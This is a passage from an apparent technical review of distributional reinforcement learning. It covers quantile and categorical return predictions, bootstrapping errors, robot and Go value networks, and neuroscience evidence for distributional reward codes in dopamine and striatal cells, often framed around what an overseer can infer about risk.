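Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, reversed the arrangement. Their agent, QR-DQN, has N outputs for each action, each with a fixed probability of 1/N, and learns which return belongs to each. Because the agent learns the returns, its designers no longer have to choose a range for them. The outputs estimate quantiles at evenly spaced midpoints, so ten outputs estimate the 5%, 15%, 25% quantiles and so on up to 95%.

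Let θ be the current estimate of the quantile at share τ, y a sampled return and α a small step size. The slope of the pinball loss gives the update rule:

- if y is at or above θ, raise θ by ατ
- if y is below θ, lower θ by α(1 − τ)

For the median, the two moves are the same size. For the 5% quantile, a move down is 19 times as large as a move up, so the estimate settles where results fall below it about 5% of the time. In general, the average move is α(τ − P(y < θ)), which is zero when the probability of a result below θ equals τ. When the agent bootstraps, it has no complete return to use as y, so it computes an update with y = r + γθ′ for each of the N outputs θ′ for the next situation, then averages the updates.

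While the estimate of B's 5% quantile is between −90 and 10, a result has a 1% chance of falling below it. The estimate therefore moves up by 0.05α − 0.01α = 0.04α on average, until it reaches 10. The higher quantile estimates also climb to 10, so all ten outputs end there. The agent then predicts a certain 10 for B and misses the 1% chance of a disaster.

With 200 outputs, the midpoints are 0.25%, 0.75%, 1.25% and so on. The first two lie below 1%, so they settle at −90, and the other 198 settle at 10. The share of outputs at −90 is then 2 out of 200, or 1%, which is exactly the right probability. The next table compares the predictions for B after ideal training.

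| Prediction for B | Worst return shown | Its probability | Mean | CVaR at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | −90 | 1% | 9 | −10 |
| 10 quantiles | 10 | 100% | 10 | 10 |
| 200 quantiles | −90 | 1% | 9 | −10 |
| 51 points from −10 to 10 | −10 | 1% | 9.8 | 6 |

Rarer disasters need far more outputs. An agent can register an event with a probability of one in a million only if its lowest midpoint is below that probability, which takes more than 500,000 evenly spaced outputs.

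Estimates in the tail also take longer to train. The 0.25% estimate for B moves down by an average of 0.0075α per play, so if it starts at 0 and α is 1, it needs about 12,000 plays to reach −90. A larger loss would not speed this up, because each update depends only on whether the result is below the estimate, not by how far.

Dabney and colleagues got their best scores with a smoothed version of the loss. It behaves like a weighted squared error when the result is close to the estimate, and like the pinball loss otherwise. Weighted squared error is the loss for expectiles, which the next section explains, so its outputs are not exactly quantiles. If the smoothing covers errors up to 1, the disaster makes the 5% output for B settle at about 9.8 instead of 10. An overseer who took this number for a quantile would wrongly conclude that B's result is below 9.8 in 5% of cases.

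### Implicit quantile networks

Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, groups QR-DQN with implicit quantile networks, which remove the fixed list of midpoints. An implicit quantile network takes the share τ as an extra input and outputs the quantile for that share. At each training step, the algorithm draws a random τ for the current situation and several random shares τ′ for the next one. For each τ′, it computes r plus γ times the network's output, and it uses the results as sampled returns in the pinball loss for τ. To choose an action, the agent approximates the mean by averaging the outputs for several random shares.

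Designers can make the agent cautious by having it draw only shares below 5% when it acts. The average then approximates the CVaR at 5%, which is −10 for B, so the agent would choose A. The tail of the prediction therefore affects this agent's behaviour. The same change is possible in QR-DQN, where the average of the lowest ten of 200 outputs for B is also −10.

An overseer can query an implicit quantile network for any quantile, even the one-in-a-million quantile, and will always get a number, but that number may be based on very little data. Only 1% of the quantile levels drawn during training fall below 1%, and B's true quantiles jump from −90 to 10 at exactly that level. A network that has learned a smooth curve instead of this jump will predict some returns between −90 and 10, which B never produces.

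### Errors from bootstrapping

Suppose a robot must pass through ten doorways. At each one it has a 1% chance of a crash that ends the run with a reward of −90. If it gets through all ten, it receives 10. Rewards are not discounted. At the start, the chance of a crash somewhere in the run is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%, so the true 5% quantile of the return is −90.

For an agent with ten quantile outputs, the last doorway is another version of B, and all ten outputs settle at 10. At the ninth doorway, the agent's targets are −90 in 1% of cases and otherwise the last doorway's ten outputs, which all equal 10. These targets again have a 1% chance of a loss, so the outputs again settle at 10. The same happens at every earlier doorway, and the agent predicts 10 with certainty from the start. If it had learned from the total reward of complete runs, its 5% output would have settled at −90.

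The ten quantiles at one doorway are not enough to calculate the ten at the doorway before. Dabney and colleagues proved that their method converges to a single set of predictions for a fixed policy, but in this example that set is wrong. Using 200 outputs would make the error much smaller. A categorical output with points at −90 and 10 would eliminate the error, because each update would pass the exact probability of a crash back to the previous doorway.

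Some statistics do not have this problem. By the ordinary Bellman equation, the mean at one step depends only on the rewards and the means at the next step. The mean and variance together also avoid it, since Sobel showed in 1982, as Luis and colleagues note, that the higher moments of the return follow a Bellman equation of their own. But as the first section showed, the mean and variance do not distinguish a rare disaster from a rare windfall. In 2019, Rowland and colleagues studied the general question of which statistics an agent can learn in this way, and Luis and colleagues draw on that work in choosing to track evenly spaced quantiles. It matters to an overseer whether training used bootstrapped predictions or complete returns, because two networks with identical outputs can have very different errors in the tail.

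### Reward, discounting and policy

Even an exact return distribution reflects only what the reward measures. If the designers of a warehouse robot reward delivered boxes and penalise falls, but forget to penalise collisions with people, a collision has no effect on the return unless it delays a delivery. The predicted distribution could therefore have a short, harmless-looking tail even when the robot is about to injure someone.

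Discounting hides harm that comes late. With a discount factor of 0.99, a loss of 90 counts as about 33 if it happens 100 steps from now, and as about 0.6 if 500 steps from now. An overseer who looks for returns below −50 would miss both. The overseer also can't undo the discounting afterwards, because a return of −33 could come from a loss of 90 in 100 steps or an immediate loss of 33.

The distribution also depends on what the agent does next. In the example with a discount factor of 0.9, the chance of a large loss was 0.5% only because the policy picked B half the time. If a supervisor ordered the agent to pick B every time, the chance would double, and the old prediction would be wrong even though the environment was the same. An overseer who plans to change the agent's behaviour therefore needs predictions for the new behaviour.

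### Chance without ignorance

A return distribution covers only aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness in the outcomes themselves, as Bellemare and colleagues say of theirs. If one agent plays B 200 times without a loss and another plays it 20,000 times without a loss, a return distribution fitted to either record puts all its probability on 10.

Bayesian reinforcement learning captures the difference in evidence by keeping a distribution over possible environments. Repeatedly drawing an environment from it and computing the mean return there gives samples from a distribution over values. Suppose the agent initially treats every loss rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After 200 plays without a loss, its average estimate of B's value is about 9.5, the 5% quantile of its distribution over values is about 8.5, and it assigns a 13% probability to B being worth less than A. After 20,000 plays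 without a loss, the 5% quantile is about 9.98, and the probability it assigns to B being worth less than A is practically zero.

As the agent gets more data, the distribution over values narrows to a single number, while the return distribution approaches the real spread of results, which may be wide. An overseer who confuses the two could take a narrow distribution over values as evidence that B is safe, when it only shows that the agent has learned B's mean return.

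Luis and colleagues use quantile regression to learn the distribution over values, so their agent outputs a list of quantiles, as QR-DQN does. The two lists mean different things, but a reader can tell them apart only by knowing how each agent was trained. Other researchers try to capture both kinds of uncertainty by training several networks, each with its own return distribution. The spread within each network's distribution represents chance, and the disagreement between networks represents ignorance. In their own control tasks, Luis and colleagues got better performance from value quantiles than from such a group of networks, but those results don't show whether either method's forecasts are well calibrated.

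### Value heads that only look like distributions

A network can output probabilities over a range of returns without predicting a distribution of returns. Some designers train an ordinary value estimate as a classification problem, because cross-entropy over a fixed set of categories is fairly easy to minimise. They convert each target from a single number into probabilities over fixed points in the range of returns. The two-hot method splits the probability between the two points nearest the target. HL-Gauss spreads it over more points in a bell curve around the target. In both cases the designers need only the mean of the output, and the spread exists for numerical reasons.

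Suppose an action gives no reward and leads to B, there is no discounting, and the fixed points are the even numbers from −100 to 100. The categorical method behind C51 would pass B's whole distribution back, including the 1% chance of −90. A two-hot value head receives only B's mean, 9, as its target, so it learns a 50% chance of 8 and a 50% chance of 10. This output omits the possible disaster, and its spread doesn't reflect any real variation in returns. HL-Gauss with a standard deviation of 2 would show about a 2% chance of a return below 5, whether B carried the risk of −90 or always returned 9.

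The case is less clear for B itself, where the episode ends after one play. The targets are real results, −90 or 10, so even a two-hot head learns the 1% chance of disaster. A two-hot head's output can therefore include real chance from the next step but none from later steps, with artificial spread everywhere. An overseer can't tell these apart from the shape of the output, and has to find out how the designers computed the training targets.

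### Robots with distributional value functions

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues at Physical Intelligence (*$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$*, 2025) trained robots to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. A separate value network takes the camera images and the instruction, and outputs probabilities over 201 ranges of return. The return is minus the number of steps until the robot succeeds, with a large extra penalty for failure. They trained this network on the returns of complete episodes, so its output is a real return distribution and avoids bootstrapping errors. The probability it gives to the lowest returns should forecast failure.

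During training, the researchers use the mean of the predicted distribution to work out whether each recorded action did better than a set threshold, then add the text "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" to the policy's input. The policy never receives the forecast itself. When the robot works on its own, the text is always "Advantage: positive". The policy can run without the value network, although an overseer could run the network alongside it as a monitor.

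Such a monitor would estimate risk for the wrong policy. The value network learns from human demonstrations and from attempts by earlier versions of the robot, and the researchers then use it to train a better version. Amin and colleagues report that their method roughly halved the failure rate on some of the hardest tasks. If a new policy's failure rate is half the rate in the value network's training data, a forecast that matched those data perfectly would be twice the true rate. Overestimating risk is fairly safe, but the network could also miss kinds of failure that the earlier versions never ran into.

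In *Value as Memory*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) keep the value network running while the robot works. At each step, the policy receives the means of the network's recent predictions, which show whether the task is progressing, stalled or going backwards. The policy needs this information because two stages of a task can look almost identical in the camera images. Adding these inputs raised the success rate by an average of 29.4 percentage points across three tasks.

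The researchers also ran an experiment similar to the interventions described in the previous section. They left the trained policies unchanged and replaced only their value networks with versions from earlier in training.

| Task | Original value network | Trained on demonstrations only | From after the warm-up stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box assembly | 96.7% | 80.0% | 85.0% |
| Laundry folding | 88.9% | 71.1% | 68.9% |
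| Magnetic toy bus assembly | 76.7% | 40.0% | 50.0% |

Success fell in every case, so the robots' behaviour depends on the value estimate. The experiment does not show that they respond to risk, because the policy receives only the mean, and a robot that is certain to finish slowly can have the same mean as one that will either finish quickly or fail. An unfamiliar value network might also disrupt the policy because its numbers follow a different pattern.

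The meaning of the full distribution changes during training too. Yu and colleagues first train the value network on successful demonstrations, where the target is a bell curve centred on the fraction of the task completed. They choose the width of that curve, so the initial spread contains no information about risk. Later the network learns a real return distribution by bootstrapping, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. But whenever a human takes over from the robot, they also add a copy of the run that ends in failure at that moment. This teaches the network to recognise when the robot is stuck, but the probability near zero then reflects human takeovers as well as the chance that the task fails.

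Both teams judge their robots mainly by success rate, and Amin and colleagues also by tasks finished per hour. These measures do not test whether failures to which the value network assigns a 1% probability happen 1% of the time. A direct test would be slow. A thousand attempts at box assembly, under Yu and colleagues' two-minute limit, could take 33 hours and would produce only about ten failures at a failure rate of 1%.

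### KataGo's score predictions

KataGo, an open-source program that plays the board game Go, predicts the final score as well as the winner. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, explains that this was meant to speed up learning. A win or a loss gives only one bit of information about a long game, while the final margin and the owner of each point on the board show what went wrong.

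The network assigns a probability to every possible score difference and learns from the final scores of self-play games, without bootstrapping. One part of its loss rewards a high probability on the exact score. Another compares cumulative probabilities, so a forecast that is off by one point is penalized less than one that is off by fifty. The program's search uses only the mean and variance of the prediction and assumes the scores are normally distributed, which discards whatever the network has learned about the shape of the tail.

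KataGo still reports these predictions when people use it. Its documentation lists a standard deviation of the final score for each move, but warns that the search makes this number much too high, so it is useful only for comparison. *The ProfessionAl Go annotation datasEt (PAGE)* (2022), a collection of annotated professional games, includes the same kind of measure and likewise describes it as inflated by the search but still a good indicator of uncertainty.

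A sample output in the documentation shows how large the error can be. KataGo gives the current player an 87% chance of winning, with an average final margin of 10.5 points and a standard deviation of 24 points. A normal curve with that mean and standard deviation would give only a 67% chance of finishing ahead. To match the 87%, the standard deviation would need to be about 9.4 points. Real Go scores need not follow a normal curve, which could explain part of the gap, but given the documentation's warning, much of it probably comes from the search. KataGo also reports the standard deviation that the network predicts before any search, which is probably the better number for an overseer to use.

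Two further outputs estimate the short-term uncertainty in the network's own evaluation, one for the chance of winning and one for the score. They are closer to a forecast of the program's error than of the game's result. The error can be small even when the range of possible final scores is wide, and it can be large when the network predicts a narrow range that a few moves of search would overturn.

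Checking the tails of the predicted score distribution would be much easier for KataGo than checking a robot's predictions. KataGo's main training run alone produced 4.2 million games, so even an outcome with a predicted chance of one in ten thousand should have hundreds of examples. The check would apply only to KataGo's games against itself, since its score predictions describe those games.

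## How animal brains carry reward distributions

A mouse's brain may hold a forecast similar to a distributional agent's, but it would be spread over many cells rather than given in labelled outputs, so researchers have to use recordings to work out what the cells represent. Neuroscientists have looked for such forecasts in mice and monkeys, and their experiments are among the most careful attempts so far to decode a representation of risk that nobody designed.

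Researchers are looking for a population code, in which each cell carries one prediction of reward with its own bias, some too high and some too low. They can recover the distribution of possible rewards only from the whole set of cells.

### Expectiles from unequal learning rates

Suppose a cell predicts the size of the next reward, and call its prediction V. After each reward the prediction changes in proportion to the error:

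- if the reward is above V, V rises by α⁺ × (reward − V)
- if the reward is below V, V falls by α⁻ × (V − reward)

This differs from the quantile rule in the previous section, where the size of the error did not affect the update. V settles at the mean if the two learning rates are equal, and otherwise at an expectile, which is a mean that gives more weight to results on one side. The level of the expectile is the cell's asymmetry, τ = α⁺ / (α⁺ + α⁻). Neuroscientists call cells with a high τ optimistic and those with a low τ pessimistic.

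If the reward is equally likely to be 2 or 6 microlitres (μl) of water, the prediction V stops drifting when the average rise equals the average fall. This means τ(6 − V) = (1 − τ)(V − 2), so V = 2 + 4τ.

| Asymmetry τ | Prediction for 2 or 6 at even odds | Prediction for a sure 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 4 |

The cells' predictions are more spread out for the gamble than for the sure reward. The mean is 4 in both columns, so a researcher who averaged over the cells would see no difference.

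Three cells are too few to identify the distribution. A reward of 1, 4 or 7 with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25% also produces predictions of 3, 4 and 5. A fourth cell with an asymmetry of 0.9 would distinguish the two gambles, since it would settle at 5.6 for the first and 6 for the second.

Expectiles are more sensitive to rare disasters than quantiles are. For action B, which pays 10 but loses 90 in 1% of cases, ten evenly spaced quantile estimates all settle at 10. A cell with an asymmetry of 0.25 would settle at about 7.1, and one with an asymmetry of 0.01 at −40. A bigger loss would pull both lower. But the first cell would also settle at about 7.1 for a coin flip between 5.1 and 12.9, so an observer could not tell from that cell alone whether the danger was a rare disaster or ordinary variation.

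### Dopamine cells with different reversal points

Dopamine cells in the midbrain fire faster than usual when a reward is better than predicted and slower when it is worse. According to the standard theory, they all signal the same prediction error, measured from the same mean expected reward. If so, they should all have the same reversal point, the reward size at which a cell's response changes from a drop in firing to a rise.

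Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, checked this in existing recordings from mice. On each trial, the mouse received one of seven amounts of water, from 0.1 to 20 μl, chosen at random. The 40 recorded cells had reversal points ranging from between the two smallest amounts to between the two largest. When the mice received 5 μl, 13 cells fired significantly above their baseline and 10 fired significantly below it. These differences between cells were stable, since reversal points estimated from a random half of the trials correlated at 0.58 with those from the other half.

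A second task varied the probability of reward and kept its size at 3.75 μl. Three odours signalled a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of water. If each cell learns an expectile, and the full reward counts as 1, a cell with an asymmetry of 0.25 should settle at 0.04, 0.25 and 0.75 for the three odours, and one with an asymmetry of 0.75 at 0.25, 0.75 and 0.96. The response to the 50% odour should therefore be closer to the 10% response in the first cell and closer to the 90% response in the second. Of 31 dopamine cells, 9 were significantly pessimistic, like the first cell, and 10 were significantly optimistic, like the second, compared with about three in total expected by chance.

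Most of these cells were recorded in different sessions, so they could appear to differ only because a mouse expected more water on one day than another. Dabney and colleagues doubt this explanation because how optimistic a cell looked had no relation to how much the mouse licked in anticipation, and because cells recorded at the same time in one animal also differed.

More specifically, the learning rule predicts that cells that respond more steeply to good surprises than to bad ones have higher reversal points, because the same imbalance pushes their predictions up. The researchers measured the slope of each cell's response above and below its reversal point, and found a clear correlation between the asymmetry of the slopes and the reversal point. The correlation also held within the animal with the most recorded cells.

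These two measurements were enough to decode a distribution. The decoder treated each cell's reversal point as the expectile at the level given by its asymmetry, then searched for the distribution that best fitted all 40 cells. The decoded distribution reproduced several peaks of the true reward distribution. The same procedure failed on a simulation in which every cell learned the mean.

Nobody trained this decoder on the true distribution, so it could not learn the answer itself, as a probe fitted to labels can. The theory of expectiles specified how to interpret each cell's numbers. The researchers did help the decoder by limiting the search to the range of rewards in the task. Without that limit, the results were similar but more variable.

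### Simpler explanations for the differences between cells

Random noise or fixed differences between individual cells might look like a distributional code. In their paper's supplement, Dabney and colleagues compared simulations of several alternatives with the recordings from the task with seven reward sizes.

| Model | Reversal points differ reliably | They rise with asymmetry |
|---|---|---|
| One shared error plus noise | No | No |
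| Shared error plus a fixed bias in each cell | No, subtracting the baseline removes the bias | No differences to correlate |
| The same bias, with responses that level off at extremes | Yes, as an artefact | No, they fall |
| A bias that appears only when the reward arrives | Yes | No |
| Cells differ in asymmetry, but the brain averages their errors before learning | Only as an artefact, if responses level off | No |
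| Cells differ in how their targets learn, not in how they fire | Yes | No |
| Recorded dopamine cells | Yes | Yes |

The third model surprised the researchers because all its simulated cells had the same true reversal point, yet noise combined with the levelling-off made their estimated points differ consistently enough to pass the split-half test. A stable difference between cells is therefore weak evidence by itself. The correlation with asymmetry counts against this model. So does the fact that, in the simulation, more than 5% of cells never responded positively while more than 5% responded negatively to the same reward size.

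The sixth model is a form of distributional learning in which the imbalance between good and bad surprises lies in the synapses that receive dopamine. The imbalance therefore need not show in the firing of dopamine cells. The correlation means this can't be the only mechanism, but it could operate alongside the other one.

### Two odours with the same mean reward

Dopamine cells send much of their output to the striatum, a deep brain structure thought to store predictions of reward. In *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning*, Lowet, Zheng and colleagues (2025) looked there for a reward distribution that the animal holds before the reward arrives. Their January 2024 preprint describes the experiment in detail.

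Thirsty mice learned how much water to expect after each of six odours. Two odours were followed by no water, two by 4 μl (Fixed), and two by either 2 or 6 μl with equal probability (Variable). Fixed and Variable odours have the same mean reward, so a brain that stores only the mean should respond to both in the same way. Using two odours for each distribution lets researchers separate a response to the distribution from a response to a particular odour.

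The mice licked in anticipation of water, but no more for one kind of rewarded odour than for the other. Their facial movements, whisking, pupil size and running did not reliably differ between the two either. This matters because a difference in movement would produce a difference in recorded brain activity that had nothing to do with risk.

Lowet and colleagues recorded 13,997 cells in 12 mice and analysed the last second before the reward, when the odour had gone and the mouse was still waiting. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the activity of the whole population varies most. The first direction accounted for 73% of the variation between odours and separated rewarded odours from unrewarded ones. The second accounted for 10% and separated the Fixed odours from the Variable ones. Odours with the same reward distribution produced more similar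 activity than odours with the same mean reward but different distributions.

A decoder trained to tell one Fixed odour from one Variable odour performed above chance on the other, unseen pair. The difference between a sure reward and a gamble therefore pointed in roughly the same direction for both pairs, and this direction was separate from the one for the mean. In the earlier warehouse robot example, this would be a readout that works on wet floors after training only on dry ones.

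The code was visible only across the population of cells, so a search for individual "risk cells" would have missed it. Some cells fired more for both Variable odours, and others for both Fixed ones. But the researchers found fewer cells whose firing followed the variance of the reward than the cells' responses to particular odours would have produced by chance.

Lowet and colleagues also trained a neural network to output the complete reward distribution from the recorded activity, and it worked even on odours left out of training. But the experiment had only three distributions, so a decoder that could tell "sure" from "uncertain" could supply the values 2 and 6 from its training. The two main types of striatal cell provide better evidence that the brain represents more than general uncertainty.

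### Dopamine and the two tails

Most cells in the striatum carry one of two dopamine receptors, D1 or D2. Dopamine strengthens the inputs to D1 cells mainly after good surprises, and a lack of dopamine strengthens the inputs to D2 cells mainly after bad ones. Lowet and colleagues propose that D1 cells therefore learn optimistic predictions and D2 cells pessimistic ones, and that D2 cells also fire less as their prediction rises.

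The expectile example shows how to test this. An optimistic cell predicts 5 for the Variable odour and 4 for the Fixed one, so Variable should lie further from Nothing than Fixed does. A pessimistic cell predicts 3 for Variable and 4 for Fixed, so Variable should lie closer to Nothing. The researchers made each cell type glow when active and imaged 945 D1 cells and 1,106 D2 cells. In each type, the main direction of activity showed the predicted order. On this evidence, D1 cells favour the right tail of the reward distribution and D2 cells favour the left.

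However, the result does not require a complete distribution. *Dopamine encoding of novelty facilitates efficient uncertainty-driven exploration* describes an older model in which the D1 and D2 pathways together learn only two numbers, the mean reward and the average deviation from it. Such a code could also separate Fixed from Variable, and with a symmetrical gamble it is hard to distinguish from a full set of expectiles. However, it could not single out a rare disaster.

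To test whether the code depends on dopamine, the researchers injected a toxin into one side of the brain before training, killing many of the dopamine cells that supply the lower outer part of the striatum. They later recorded from both sides in five mice. Rewarded and unrewarded odours were equally well separated on the two sides, but Fixed and Variable odours were less distinct on the damaged side, and the direction between them was less consistent across the two pairs of odours.

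The damage thus disrupted the distributional code but spared the mean. The brain may still need dopamine to learn the mean. Lowet and colleagues point out that some dopamine cells survived the toxin, and that the healthy side may have passed information about the mean to the damaged side through the cortex.

A final experiment used light to switch D1 or D2 cells on or off while mice waited for water. This changed how much the mice licked, and the pattern of changes across odours matched a model in which licking follows the average of all the cells' predictions. The cells' activity therefore affects behaviour. But in the simple example, the average is the same for a sure 4 and a gamble on 2 or 6, so an effect on licking does not show that mice act on the spread. The mice were also not given a choice between odours, which could have revealed a preference for or against risk.

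### Monkey cortex

Muller, Butler and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex*, found a similar pattern in macaques. Two monkeys chose between pictures that signalled different probabilities of a fixed reward. The researchers recorded from the anterior cingulate cortex, a region at the front of the brain involved in learning and decisions, and focused on 41 cells there that responded like prediction-error cells. The cells had different reversal points, and a cell's reversal point with one set of pictures predicted its reversal point with a second set (a correlation of 0.41). This rules out the possibility that a cell merely preferred the look of one picture. The more strongly a cell responded to good outcomes relative to bad ones, the higher its reversal point tended to be.

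Reversal points are harder to measure directly in cortical cells than in dopamine cells, because cortical cells often fire above their resting rate for every cue. Muller and colleagues therefore defined the reversal point relative to the cell's average response across cues, which makes it mainly a measure of how curved the response is. They did not try to decode a reward distribution, since the true one was uniform and had no peaks to recover.

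In the second dataset, two other monkeys tracked the values of four cues, which changed every five to nine trials. If cells learn expectiles, an optimistic cell should revise its prediction quickly after good news and slowly after bad news, and a pessimistic cell should do the reverse. A model that gave each cell separate learning rates for good and bad news predicted held-out activity better than a model with one rate. This learning asymmetry was stable between halves of the data, with a correlation of 0.62 among the 33 cells that met a stricter definition of prediction error.

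The researchers found no reliable evidence of the code in two neighbouring regions, the orbitofrontal and lateral prefrontal cortex. Few cells there signalled prediction errors, so the search may have been too weak to detect the code.

### Size and timing together

Rewards also differ in when they arrive. Sousa, Bujalski and colleagues (2025), in *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons*, propose that dopamine cells jointly represent a reward's size and delay. The underlying algorithm, which Sousa (2024) set out in a doctoral thesis, learns a joint distribution. This gives a probability to each combination of size and delay, so "a large reward late" and "a small reward soon" remain distinct.

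Cells can represent delay if they discount the future at different rates. A second rate would resolve the ambiguity from the previous section, where a loss of 90 that was 100 steps away looked the same as an immediate loss of 33 under a discount factor of 0.99. With a factor of 0.95, the later loss counts as about 0.5, while the immediate loss still counts as 33.

The Champalimaud Foundation (2025), where much of the work took place, reports that the decoded map predicted the animals' anticipatory behaviour, and that the cells' tuning shifted when rewards usually came late. Sousa and colleagues list a small sample of 43 identified dopamine cells from six animals, with 29 of the cells coming from just two animals.

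### Rival accounts

Several researchers have explained the dopamine recordings differently, and some question whether the brain has a probabilistic code for value. Two of these explanations are specific enough to compare with the data.

**Normalised reinforcement learning.** In Louie (2022), in *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning*, each cell has one learning rate, for good and bad surprises alike. The cell first converts a reward R into a subjective value that levels off for large rewards:

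U = Rⁿ / (σⁿ + Rⁿ)

Each cell then learns the ordinary mean of U. The exponent n is typically about 2, and σ, which sets how soon the curve levels off, differs between cells. With n = 2 and a reward equally likely to be 2 or 6, the reversal point is about 3.1 for a cell with σ = 2 and about 4.2 for one with σ = 10. If the reward is always 4, both cells reverse at 4. So the curvature alone produces pessimistic and optimistic cells, and it would also make cells respond differently to Fixed and Variable odours.

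Louie simulated 40 such units with the seven water amounts from the mouse task. Their reversal points differed and rose with asymmetry, as in the real cells. The expectile decoder also recovered the symmetrical, skewed and multi-peaked distributions that units were trained on. Louie presents the model as a possible mechanism for distributional learning, so it challenges the explanation based on unequal learning rates more than the claim that brains carry a distributional code.

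The task with a fixed reward size is a better test. If the only outcomes are 3.75 μl and nothing, U takes just two values, and every cell's prediction is proportional to the probability of reward. Each cell's response to the 50% odour should then be exactly midway between its responses to the other two. In the recordings, 19 of 31 cells responded significantly above or below that midpoint. The monkeys in the first cortical dataset also worked for a reward of fixed size. To explain these results, the model would have to apply its curve to the learned predictions as well as to the rewards. Muller and colleagues do regard normalisation as a possible source of the curved responses they found.

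Unequal learning rates can also be an artefact of the analysis. When Louie fitted a conventional model to choices simulated with a single learning rate and a curved reward scale, the fit returned two different rates.

In *Reward prediction error neurons implement an efficient code for reward*, Schütt, Kim and Ma (2024) ask how a limited number of cells, with a limited number of spikes, can report the size of a reward as precisely as possible. The best arrangement concentrates cells around common reward sizes, so their tuning covers the reward distribution. It also gives cells with high thresholds more asymmetric responses, in the direction seen in the mouse recordings.

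The theory also predicts the shape of the responses. Cells with higher thresholds respond to fewer rewards, so they can have a larger maximum response for the same average number of spikes. Their responses should also rise less steeply, because large rewards are rarer. Schütt and colleagues found both patterns in 39 of the mouse cells, with correlations of 0.64 and −0.55, respectively. Expectile learning predicts neither pattern without additions.

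Another set of recordings came from two macaques that received 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6 ml of juice or a similar liquid reward. One cue meant the three amounts were equally likely, and another meant the monkey would get 0.4 ml in 11 of 15 trials, so the mean reward was the same for both. In 31 of 40 dopamine cells, responses rose more steeply with reward size under the second cue, as an efficient code requires.

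Efficient coding and distributional reinforcement learning are compatible. Schütt and colleagues obtain the efficient code by adding rules for the slope and height of each response to the learning rule from distributional reinforcement learning. Under efficient coding, though, the cells may be reporting the reward that has just arrived. Past rewards would have shaped their tuning, so an outside decoder could recover the reward distribution from it even if the brain never used that distribution as a forecast. The striatal recordings are harder to explain this way, because the difference between Fixed and Variable odours appears before any reward arrives.

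| Observation | Expectile learning | Normalised learning | Efficient coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal points differ and rise with asymmetry | Predicts it | Predicts it | Predicts it |
| Cells disagree about a 50% chance of a fixed reward | Predicts it | Does not, in its basic form | Does not address it |
| Maximum response rises and slope falls with threshold | Needs additions | Does not address it | Predicts it |
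| Sure and variable rewards differ before delivery | Predicts it | Predicts it | Does not address it |

The differences between dopamine cells may not even be related to reward. Avvisati, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional coding of associative learning in discrete populations of midbrain dopamine neurons*, recorded 52 dopamine cells while mice waited for a reward that always followed a tone. Activity was related to the reward in 16 cells, to licking in 17 and to other movement in 8, with some overlap. Activity also differed with the part of the striatum that the cells probably supplied.

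In this experiment the reward was certain, so expectile predictors should all have settled on the same value and the reward should have produced no error. Yet the cells that probably supply the outer striatum responded strongly to it, perhaps partly because a mouse can't know exactly when a two-second delay ends. Avvisati and colleagues interpret the variation in the cells' responses as distributional coding tuned to the needs of each region. But a decoder that treated the cells' different predictions as a reward distribution could show a spread of rewards where there was none.

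All of these readings assume that dopamine cells signal prediction errors, which some researchers dispute. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* provides circuit-level support for the assumption. Stimulating D1 cells in one part of the striatum changed dopamine activity in nearly the way the prediction-error equation requires.

### Matched means as a decoding method

The odour experiment shows that comparing reward distributions with the same mean can reveal a neural code for risk that behaviour does not. The mice licked similarly for a sure reward and a gamble. The same design would suit an artificial agent, with at least two unrelated cues for each distribution and activations recorded before the outcome.

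The analysis has to preserve differences between units. Dabney and colleagues note that averaging across dopamine cells hides the variation among them, and that earlier studies reported marked variation but treated it as measurement error or a nuisance. The risk signal in the striatum was also small compared with the signal for the mean, so a method that kept only the strongest direction of activity would have discarded it.

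Matching the mean reward of the Fixed and Variable odours does not identify which feature of the distribution the cells follow, because the odours still differ in variance, best and worst possible reward, and whether the outcome is predictable. Testing other gambles could separate these features. For example, a reward of 3 with probability 0.8 and 8 with probability 0.2 has the same mean and variance as 2 or 6 at even odds, but it is skewed to the right. If the cells carry expectiles, an optimistic cell with an asymmetry of 0.9 should settle at about 6.5 for the skewed gamble and 5.6 for the even-odds gamble.

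### Few reward levels and no disasters

These experiments used simple distributions with moderate probabilities. In the odour task, the only uncertain outcomes had a probability of 50%. The rarest of the seven water amounts came up in 6.6% of trials, according to Schütt and colleagues. It was also the smallest, at 0.1 μl, so the rare outcome was disappointing but not harmful. The monkeys in the first cortical dataset nearly always chose cues with a 30% to 90% chance of reward. One odour in the mouse probability task signalled a likely puff of air, but the decoded distributions covered only water.

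None of these studies tested whether a brain represents a 1% chance of a severe loss. A session of 300 trials would contain about three such losses, too few to estimate how each cell responds to them. The learning rule also suggests that the representation would be unstable. Suppose a cell has learning rates of 0.01 for good surprises and 0.03 for bad ones, and its prediction for action B is at the long-run level of 7.1. A single loss would lower the prediction by about 2.9. If 200 plays passed without a loss instead, the prediction would rise to about 9.6, so even this pessimistic cell would overestimate B's mean reward of 9.

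## Value and uncertainty in agents trained only to act well

Designers usually train an agent only to collect reward. The agent doesn't have to output a distribution of returns, so an internal estimate of risk will appear only if it helps the agent choose actions, or as a by-product of something else that helps it choose.

### Which uncertainty an ordinary agent needs

Actions A and B have the same mean return, so an agent that maximises this mean gains nothing by telling them apart, even though only B can lose 90. Training doesn't push it to do so either, because in the simplest methods the average change to the network after it plays an action depends only on that action's mean return.

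Uncertainty about hidden facts matters more, because those facts can affect which action is best. Suppose again that B's chance of loss is either 1% or 5%, so B is worth either 9 or 5, and that the agent can take a sure 8 instead. B is the better choice only if the 1% version is more than 75% likely. An agent that starts at even odds and watches someone else play B should switch to it after 27 wins in a row, and it would take about 39 more wins to offset a single loss. To choose well, the agent must keep a running tally of wins and losses. An overseer who knew the two versions could convert that tally into a chance of loss on the next play, which is 2% at the switching point.

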